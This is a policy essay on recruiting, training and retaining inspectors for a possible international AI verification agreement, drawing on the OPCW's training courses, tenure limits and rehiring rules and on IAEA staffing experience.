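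By 2004 the OPCW had no new money for training, so it cut the next course to seven weeks. Its own staff taught almost all of it, on top of their normal work. Four weeks covered what every inspector needs to know, such as the convention, confidentiality rules and inspection procedures. Each specialist group had only six days of separate training. All 20 recruits passed, and the first of them went on inspections very soon afterwards.

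The OPCW said that its seven-week course in 2004 depended on placing newcomers in teams with highly experienced inspectors, which a new AI inspectorate would not have. Later courses were longer, at 13 weeks for 12 people in 2016 (OPCW, *New Group of Chemical Weapons Inspectors Finish Training and Stand Ready*, 2016) and 14 weeks for seven people in 2020 (OPCW, 2020). Seven weeks was probably all the organization could manage in 2004, and less than it wanted.

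### Training people before anyone needs them

The CTBTO cannot conduct inspections yet because the test-ban treaty has not taken effect, but it runs repeated courses for experts whom governments nominate. It has also held two very large practice inspections, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, which tested equipment and procedures as well as people. UNMOVIC also could not inspect until late 2002, and it used its courses to train both its core staff and the reservists on its roster.

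The United States has tried to increase the number of specialists available to recruit later. In 2008, its National Nuclear Security Administration began the Next Generation Safeguards Initiative, partly because many American safeguards experts were close to retirement. The program supported university courses, summer schools and internships at the national laboratories. In Europe, the Politecnico di Milano and a network of nuclear educators launched a one-year master's degree in safeguards, according to World Nuclear News' *ENEN launches Master's course on nuclear safeguards* (2021).

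The OPCW also runs a nine-week associate program that prepares people for jobs either at the OPCW or in the bodies that apply the convention in their home countries (OPCW, 2024). An AI inspectorate would benefit from a similar program, since national officials would prepare declarations and receive its inspectors.

### What exists for AI

Training for AI verification consists mostly of research projects. Krawec compared the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents as a fellow of ERA:AI, which supports research on AI risks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues produced their treaty data in a two-day research sprint. These programs teach people to write about inspection, which is useful for designing an agreement, but neither appears to train them to carry out inspections.

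The field is also very small. The Future of Life Institute initiated a workshop in Berkeley that brought together about 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits. The OPCW's first course had more than three times as many people. The engineers at the workshop became more interested in building small demonstrations of network taps and of secure computers for repeating a company's calculations. Participants thought the field was short of talent and money, and that mainland China had almost no researchers working on treaty verification.

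No university seems to offer a degree in AI verification. The national AI institutes train their staff on the job, but they mainly test finished models, so many of their staff would still have to learn to read a training log. Governments could change this, but the current proposals focus on devices. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) makes verification one of seven areas for US action and describes the aim as developing verification technology faster.

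Nobody seems to have published an account of a mock data center inspection or a count of people trained to inspect data centers. There are probably almost no trained AI inspectors.

### Turning an engineer into an inspector

Engineers who become inspectors have to learn how to handle evidence. If an engineer found a suspicious log on a server in her old job, she would open it, search it and perhaps copy it to her laptop. As an inspector, she would ask the company to copy it while both sides watch, then immediately compute a hash of the copy and have both sides sign a record of the hash and the time. One sealed copy would stay with the company. If the company later claimed that the inspectors had altered the log, anyone could recompute the hash of the inspectors' copy and compare it with the signed record.

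An inspector has to learn the limits of her access. If the agreement lets her see job records but not the code of a commercial product, she may not open the code just because it would answer her question. She should ask for other evidence, such as the job's power use, and record any refusal in the report. Good engineers are used to fixing problems directly, so they may need more practice at staying within these limits than at anything else.

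Confidentiality involves more than protecting documents. An engineer who helps a company repair its logging software may reveal a method she learned at a competitor. Trainers could stage this situation in an exercise and see who offers to help.

Interviewing also takes practice. An engineer who asks "You restarted the run because a chip failed, didn't you?" has given the employee an excuse. She should ask what happened that day, let the employee finish, and only then compare the answer with the record. Police forces, tax authorities and aviation accident investigators already teach these skills, so the inspectorate could buy this part of the course.

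### Teaching an arms-control inspector about AI

Nuclear inspectors already know how to work out how much material a plant should have from what it started with, what came in, and what went out. The same method works for chip time. A data center with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the job records account for 610,000 and the repair records for 40,000, then 70,000 remain unexplained, the equivalent of about 97 chips running all month. H100 chips running at half speed would perform about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in those hours. Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run of that size.

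Inspectors can learn to do this calculation in a few days, but learning what usually explains the gap takes longer. Chips sit idle between jobs, engineers reserve machines without using them, and failed jobs sometimes vanish from the records. The course should therefore use many real records, most of them showing no violation, so that inspectors learn to recognize ordinary disorder.

Inspectors also need to understand a training run from beginning to end. A team prepares data, tests settings on small models, and then starts a large run that uses thousands of chips for weeks. The model's error falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The team regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and restarts from the latest one when hardware fails. An inspector who knows this can ask for the checkpoints, compare their dates with the job records, and notice if a week is missing.

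A few months of teaching won't enable a retrained arms-control inspector to decide whether a declared job should have taken half as many chips, because that judgment comes from having run such jobs. These inspectors would be most useful as team leaders, chip accountants and interviewers, while retrained engineers would assess the logs.

### What a mixed team need not learn

If every team includes both engineers and arms-control inspectors, the engineers can skip treaty history and most of the law, the arms-control inspectors don't have to write training code, and neither group has to design cryptographic tools. But every member should know the rules on access, evidence and secrets, because one person's mistake can discredit the whole team's work. Each should also know enough about the others' jobs to see when to ask for their help. For example, an interviewer who hears that developers "lost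 the checkpoints" should know to bring in an engineer.

A 20-week course, as long as the OPCW's first one, could look like this.

| Weeks | Engineers | Arms-control inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | The agreement, access rights, evidence, confidentiality and security | The same, together |
| 5–9 | Interviewing, negotiating with hosts, random sampling, writing findings | Chips and clusters, training runs, job records, power data |
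| 10–13 | Checking chips, hashes and meters on a practice cluster | The same, in mixed teams |
| 14–17 | Practice inspections, including one at a working data center | The same, in mixed teams |
| 18–20 | Searching for violations that the trainers have hidden; examinations | The same, in mixed teams |

Specialists with a narrow job could leave after week 13. A chip inspector does not need the full course to start counting.

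### From signature to the first inspection

Negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty were considering training nine years before it took effect. A paper for the Conference on Disarmament (1988) concluded that states would have to exchange information beforehand so that trained staff and equipment were ready for verification from the start. A preparatory commission began work in early 1993 and by April 1994 had adopted guidelines for certifying courses that member states offered. The OPCW confirmed these in its *Guidelines for the Certification of Training Courses Offered by Member States* (1997).

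The 65th ratification, on 31 October 1996, started a 180-day countdown to the treaty's entry into force. Training began ten weeks later. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997) records that the commission had bought about 15,000 pieces of equipment by mid-April and that trainees were using three-quarters of them. It also records that, while the commission was paying for the course, 97 states together still owed 37% of the budget for this final phase.

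An AI agreement would probably have to move faster. The timetable below assumes that the agreement takes effect six months after signature and that governments have prepared beforehand.

| Months after signature | Step | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Before signature | Write the course, equip a practice cluster, hold trial inspections, check candidates | OPCW guidelines three years before the treaty took effect |
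| 0–3 | Hire about 20 core staff, borrow 20 specialists, select the first 60 direct hires | UNMOVIC scheduled its first course four months after it began work |
| 3–5 | Seven-week course for core staff and borrowed specialists | OPCW, 2004 |
| 5–10 | 20-week course for the first 60 direct hires | OPCW, 1997 |
| 6 | The agreement takes effect, and the borrowed specialists begin counting chips | OPCW trainees who left early for inspections in the US |
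| 10 | First inspections that can judge compliance | None for AI |

Without preparation, these dates would slip by about three months, so the first chip counts would begin around month nine and the first judgments of compliance around month 13. The OPCW's short course in 2004 took 570 person-days to develop. Five people would need more than five months for that, and they could hardly start until the inspectorate had hired them. Recruitment would be no faster. Applications for the OPCW's second course closed in July 1997, and training began the following January.

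### What can start before a treaty

A government or a foundation could pay now to have the course written. A government could also lend a national supercomputing center as a practice site. Such a center has thousands of chips, job records and power meters, and its managers do not fear losing trade secrets to a rival AI company. A few dozen engineers and former inspectors could spend a week there checking an inventory and looking for a computing run that the instructors had hidden. This exercise would probably give a better estimate of how many inspectors a data center needs than a calculation would.

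Analysts could start even sooner. Krawec recommends building a public database of news, research papers, patents and chip shipments, modeled on the IAEA's internal one, and notes that this would not require the consent of any state or company. Each trainee could cover a set of countries, as IAEA analysts do, and their entries would be useful even without a treaty.

Governments could also agree on standards for courses held in different countries, as the chemical weapons commission did. If American and Chinese trainers used the same exercises, each side would find it harder to dismiss the other's inspectors as unqualified. But trainers can't teach the exact rules on access until negotiators have written them, and companies are unlikely to open their model training records to people with no legal duty of secrecy.

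### How the training could fail

Course material written two years before a treaty may describe hardware and training methods that companies have since replaced. Trainers should keep lasting subjects, such as evidence, interviewing and chip accounting, separate from the technical modules, and have engineers who recently left industry rewrite those modules before each course. The IAEA's training method starts from what an inspector must be able to do and works back to the lessons. This helps because inspectors will need some skills, such as finding unexplained chip time, whichever chips companies use.

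Companies could also, with good reason, refuse access for practice inspections, since the trainees may include a competitor's former staff and have no record of keeping secrets. Chemical companies have allowed it. In a training course led by the OPCW and Malaysia, participants carried out a mock inspection at a working industrial plant, reviewing declarations and dealing with the plant's staff, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*. Hosting an exercise teaches a company's employees what an inspection involves, which may persuade some AI companies to agree. The treaty should still require each covered company to host one exercise a year.

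Even willing hosts can cancel. Belgium offered the 2004 trainees a visit to a plant that destroys old chemical weapons, but scheduling problems prevented it. The inspectorate therefore needs its own practice cluster. At about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, 128 chips would cost $4 million, and renting them for a few months a year would cost much less. A small cluster cannot reproduce the confusion of a company with thousands of employees, but trainers can hide violations in it, so they know what trainees should find.

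Passing an examination is weak evidence that an inspector would catch a cheat. All 20 OPCW recruits passed in 2004, but their results didn't show how many hidden violations they would have found. Trainers can measure a team's detection rate on a practice cluster, but they need many trials. If a team finds nine out of ten hidden runs, the trainers can be 95% confident only that it would find at least about 60% of similar ones. Governments should see these results, including the bad ones, before they decide how much to rely on inspections.

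Trainees could also leave for industry as soon as they finish, and the cooling-off rules would hardly apply to them because they would have seen only a practice cluster. Twenty weeks of a mid-grade inspector's take-home pay in Vienna is about $53,000, so ten early departures would waste more than half a million dollars. The delay would be worse, since their replacements would have to wait for the next course.

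The OPCW's early trainees received 75% of base salary plus a daily allowance, with no guarantee of a job. Few AI engineers would accept those terms. In 2004 the OPCW hired people on three-year contracts before training them, and an AI inspectorate should do the same. It could also require anyone who joins a covered company within 18 months to repay part of the training cost, or have the company pay it.

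## Keeping inspectors and keeping their skills current

After a 20-week course, a new inspector still needs months of visits beside experienced colleagues, so the inspectorate gets little from people who leave within a year or two. Inspectors also improve with long service. One who has visited the same data center eight times will notice a new cooling unit, or remember that the operator gave a different explanation for a similar gap in the records two years ago.

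An engineer's knowledge of how companies train models goes out of date while she works as an inspector. If AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, an engineer who serves seven years will see at least three such changes, and perhaps fourteen, without training a large model herself. Her skill at questioning witnesses or tracing cables will hardly suffer, because those tasks change slowly. But judging whether a computing job should have needed 4,000 chips requires knowing how efficient current software is. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly that judgment declines.

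### The OPCW's seven-year limit

The OPCW limits almost all staff to seven years of service, although the director-general can exempt linguists and locally hired support staff. Its 1999 staff regulations (OPCW, 2018) describe it as a "non-career organisation" and rule out permanent contracts. A first contract normally lasts up to three years. Extensions depend on performance and on whether the organization still needs the person's skills, and they become harder to get over time.

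Regular departures give people from more countries a chance to serve. OPCW's *Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2010) notes that filling the resulting vacancies affects the mix of nationalities on the staff. The tenure limit probably also reassures governments that the same officials will not run the organization for decades. A limit would also help an AI inspectorate bring in people with recent experience.

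The OPCW's member states have been making exceptions to its tenure policy since 2003. Their decision that year (OPCW, 2003) set turnover at one-seventh of the staff a year but, until 2009, let the director-general keep some people longer to protect the organization's finances and operations. *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (OPCW, 2006) extended that power to April 2012 as a "one-time measure".

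In 2014, the OPCW's member states allowed it to rehire former inspectors. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2014) permits this only if no other qualified candidate is available. Former inspectors had to wait at least a year before returning, could stay for at most three years, and could make up no more than 20% of the inspectors. The member states have renewed the arrangement four times. In OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019), they called it a "critical requirement" for continuity and dropped the one-year minimum wait. They also wanted returning inspectors to mentor colleagues and add to the technical databases.

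Rehiring did not prevent a heavy loss of experience in 2023. That year, 35 inspectors, 21 of them team leaders, reached the end of their regular terms, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, so an even turnover of one-seventh a year would have been about 14. The member states had expected a shortage of experienced inspectors in 2023 and 2024, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022). The pandemic contributed to the shortage along with the term limit, because it had cut the number of inspections since 2020 and newer inspectors had not gained enough experience for promotion. In the summer of 2024, the OPCW was advertising for former inspectors to lead missions, at an estimated $9,962 a month (OPCW's *Inspector (P-4) Rehire* (2024)).

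Internal auditors examined how the OPCW recruited and promoted inspectors between 2019 and 2022. They found the process well structured but in need of some improvement. Their seven recommendations, summarized in the OPCW's *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2023), covered subjects including the mix of specialisms, cross-training and rehiring decisions.

The member states have since loosened the limit further. Under OPCW (2023), up to ten people at a time can stay beyond seven years, on one-year extensions, for at most three more years. According to OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), a proposal to let former staff of all kinds return failed that year because some governments feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. In March 2025 the OPCW's Executive Council accepted a version of it. Under OPCW (2025), up to 20 former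 staff at a time can serve a second seven-year term, normally after three years away.

The founders of an AI inspectorate could avoid two decades of such negotiations by including limited powers in its statute to extend inspectors' contracts and rehire former inspectors. They would have to address objections about regional balance, since rehiring favors countries that already had inspectors. One way is to require every returning inspector to train a successor from a country with few staff.

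### How the IAEA combines short and long service

The IAEA keeps some of its staff on limited contracts and others for much longer. Member states have urged it to use its rotation policy and retirements to recruit from under-represented countries (IAEA, 2025). In 2017, the OPCW's Executive Council noted that similar non-career organizations could keep a certain percentage of their staff beyond the initial term.

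An inspectorate that keeps its staff for a long time can see many of them retire at once. In 2005, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* of a "looming human capital crisis" at the IAEA because many inspectors and safeguards managers would retire within five years. It recommended that the State Department work with the IAEA to correct personnel practices that made it harder to recruit and keep critical staff. A later GAO review lists different problems, including restrictive funding rules, the growth of nuclear power and new types of facility.

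The expected retirements resemble the OPCW's losses in 2023, since in both cases a large group was due to leave at about the same time. An AI inspectorate would be especially exposed to this problem because it would hire most of its staff within two or three years. If its first 60 recruits start together and all stay for seven years, they will leave together. To avoid this, it could limit some of them to five years and others to nine. The limit should depend on specialism, so that nobody takes a shorter one as a judgment on their ability.

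### How many people to replace each year

Once an inspectorate reaches full size, the number of inspectors it must hire each year is its total number of inspectors divided by their average stay in years. If inspectors spend their first year on the course and supervised visits, the trained share is the average stay minus one, divided by the average stay. The table applies both formulas to the 188 inspectors in the earlier illustration.

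| Average stay | Hires a year | Fully trained at any time | Inspectors needed to have 188 trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 94 | 94 (50%) | 376 |
| 3 years | 63 | 125 (67%) | 282 |
| 5 years | 38 | 150 (80%) | 235 |
| 7 years | 27 | 161 (86%) | 219 |
| 10 years | 19 | 169 (90%) | 209 |

If inspectors stayed three years on average, an inspectorate of 188 would hire 63 people a year and have only 125 fully trained inspectors. The IAEA's old rate of 15 to 25 recruits a year would sustain 188 inspectors only if they stayed about eight years or longer.

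Under a seven-year limit, the average stay would be less than seven years, because some inspectors leave earlier. If one in ten left at the end of each year for other reasons, the average stay would be ten years without the limit and 5.2 years with it, and the limit would raise the number of hires from 19 a year to 36. If a third left each year, the average would be three years without the limit and 2.8 with it, so the limit would make little difference.

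The limit therefore does the most harm when it forces out people who would otherwise have stayed. At an AI inspectorate, these would probably be the arms-control analysts, investigators and security officers, whose skills go out of date slowly. Machine-learning engineers need to update their skills more often, but they will often leave within a few years anyway. The inspectorate could offer engineers a three-year contract, renewable once, and give the others a three-year contract followed by a long-term one.

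If 60 engineers stayed for three years on average and the other 128 inspectors for seven, the inspectorate would need 38 hires a year and have about 150 trained inspectors, the same as if everybody stayed for five years. However, the engineers might feel like visitors in an organization run by its permanent staff. Reserving some chief inspector posts for the engineers would help.

### What might persuade people to stay

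The evidence on retention measures other than higher salaries is thin. Most of it comes from individual accounts or the rules of other organizations, neither of which shows whether the measures made people stay longer.

Engineers need a way to be promoted without becoming managers. The inspectorate could create a principal inspector grade for those who examine the hardest training logs. Governments that want fewer senior posts might allow only two or three of these, and most engineers would then have no prospect of reaching one. Promotion also depends on having enough inspections to learn from, as the OPCW found during the pandemic.

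Research time appeals to people who could work in a laboratory. Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* describes what he enjoyed at the British institute, where he went from spending about 80% of his advisory time on one narrow subject to spending about 80% across most of its research teams. He thinks people early in their careers can do cutting-edge safety work there while serving the public and learning from leading researchers. But if engineers spend one day a week on research, the inspectorate needs 75 of them to do the inspection work of 60 without research time. Managers will be tempted to cancel research days whenever an inspection runs late. Some of the most useful results, such as a new way to hide a training run, would be too dangerous to publish.

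Engineers also need computers to practice on. Irving writes that research requiring full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) goes most smoothly inside companies. A small cluster would keep inspectors in practice but would not teach them what goes wrong on 50,000 chips. They could learn some of that from the logs they inspect, but companies would have good reason to object if inspectors used their right of access for their own research. If the inspectorate bought a huge cluster, it would own the kind of facility it exists to inspect. Even the 128-chip practice cluster suggested earlier exceeds the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement.

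**Alternating tours** might keep skills current better than anything the inspectorate can do in-house. An engineer could spend three years as an inspector, a year or two at a national institute, and then three more years as an inspector. If she trained only once, she would be fully trained for five of her six years as an inspector, compared with two of three on a single tour. A national institute that tests new models would probably refresh her skills more than a university would, since few universities can train a large model. A frontier company would refresh them most, but the limits on later jobs would delay that move, and she would return with new conflicts of interest.

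Alternating tours fail when people do not return to the inspectorate. After two years at an institute in London, an inspector may have bought a house there, and the institute has good reason to keep her. The inspectorate could guarantee her a post for a fixed period. The OPCW's rehiring scheme offers no such guarantee, since its contracts carry no expectation of re-employment.

A completion bonus of half a year's take-home pay, about $69,000 for a mid-grade engineer in Vienna, would reward people for finishing their contracts. If 20 of the 60 engineers finished a three-year contract each year, the bonuses would cost $1.4 million a year. For someone who could take home $325,000 in California, the bonus would cover only about four and a half months of the difference in pay, and an AI company could easily add the same amount to its offer. The bonus would work best in the last year of a contract,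 when an engineer might otherwise leave a few months early. The inspectorate should pay it automatically, because a director-general who could withhold it could punish an inspector for an unwelcome finding.

Pensions can penalize staff who leave after a few years. A P-4 engineer who left Vienna after three years would get back the roughly $51,000 she had paid into the UN pension fund but lose her employer's contributions, which are twice as large. The OPCW instead has a Provident Fund, which both staff and the organization pay into. Consultants who compared the two systems for the CTBTO concluded that pensions based on final salary are most common in organizations that offer long-term security and expect little turnover.

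A pension fund that lets staff take the employer's contributions with them when they leave would suit engineers better than a guaranteed pension. It would also make leaving cheaper and expose staff to investment losses. The statute could let recruits choose, since an analyst who plans to stay for 20 years will probably prefer the guaranteed pension.

Limits on travel would help inspectors with young children. The OPCW's regulations already allow inspectors to fly above economy class on nonstop flights of more than ten hours, but this does not shorten their time away from home. A cap of 75 field days a year instead of 100 would raise the number of visiting inspectors needed in the illustration from 92 to 123. It would also slow the training of junior inspectors, who need the visits most. If they were exempt, the cap would protect only senior inspectors, whom every team needs as leaders.

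Many inspectors will leave no matter what the inspectorate offers, so it also has to preserve what they know. Written files alone are not enough. Weapons Complex Monitor reports that the US office that cleans up former nuclear weapons sites lost 409 staff in fiscal 2025. Drawing on experience at the Hanford site, GAO found that new hires struggle to replace the knowledge lost when experienced staff leave. If every departing inspector overlapped with a successor for one month, 63 departures a year would require about five extra posts. The inspectorate would need to start recruiting before people resigned, which is possible when a contract has a known end date.

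### Warnings a manager can track

An agency can spend money on retention without learning why people leave. GAO criticized the US National Nuclear Security Administration for this, according to FEDmanager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff*. The agency had offered incentive payments but did not systematically analyze its retention problems or regularly check which recruiting events produced the most candidates. GAO also wanted it to measure the results of its recruiting, as Government Executive (2024) reports.

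Refused offers are probably the earliest warning sign. To hire 63 people, the inspectorate has to make 79 offers if 80% of candidates accept, but 126 if half do. Recruiters should ask everyone who declines where they are going and why. If most mention pay, the scarcity allowance is too low. If they mention Vienna or the waiting period after leaving, a higher allowance may not help much.

Exits in the first two years are expensive, because the inspectorate has spent a year training each person. But the numbers will be small and easy to misread. If 20 engineers join in a year and each has a 10% chance of leaving early, two will leave on average, but there is a 13% chance that four or more will. One bad year is therefore weak evidence of a retention problem, and managers will learn more from careful interviews with those who left than from the percentage.

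Managers should count vacancies separately for each specialism. Nine empty posts out of 188 is a vacancy rate of only about 5%, but if all nine are among the 20 posts for engineers with frontier experience, the inspectorate has lost almost half its ability to judge a large training run. Auditors at the US nuclear regulator asked for better data controls on its workforce reports, according to NRC OIG. An inspectorate that reorganizes its specialisms every year would need them too.

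The inspectorate should measure skill decay separately. A simple measure is the number of years since each engineer last worked on a large training run. A better one is an annual test on the practice cluster, in which engineers look for planted violations based on methods that companies have adopted since the last test. If engineers who left industry four years ago find far fewer violations than recent recruits do, the inspectorate should shorten its contracts or send people on tours sooner.

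The inspectorate should keep the detailed staffing figures confidential, because a government planning to cheat could benefit from knowing, for example, that the inspectors have no chip specialists that year. Member states still need enough information to approve funding and exceptions, so independent auditors could review all the figures and report only whether each specialism is adequately staffed.

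The director-general also needs the power to act on warnings of staff shortages. The OPCW's member states knew in 2022 that 21 team leaders would reach their tenure limit the following year. The statute could let the director-general rehire former inspectors or raise the scarcity allowance without a vote whenever a quarter of the posts in a specialism have been empty for six months.
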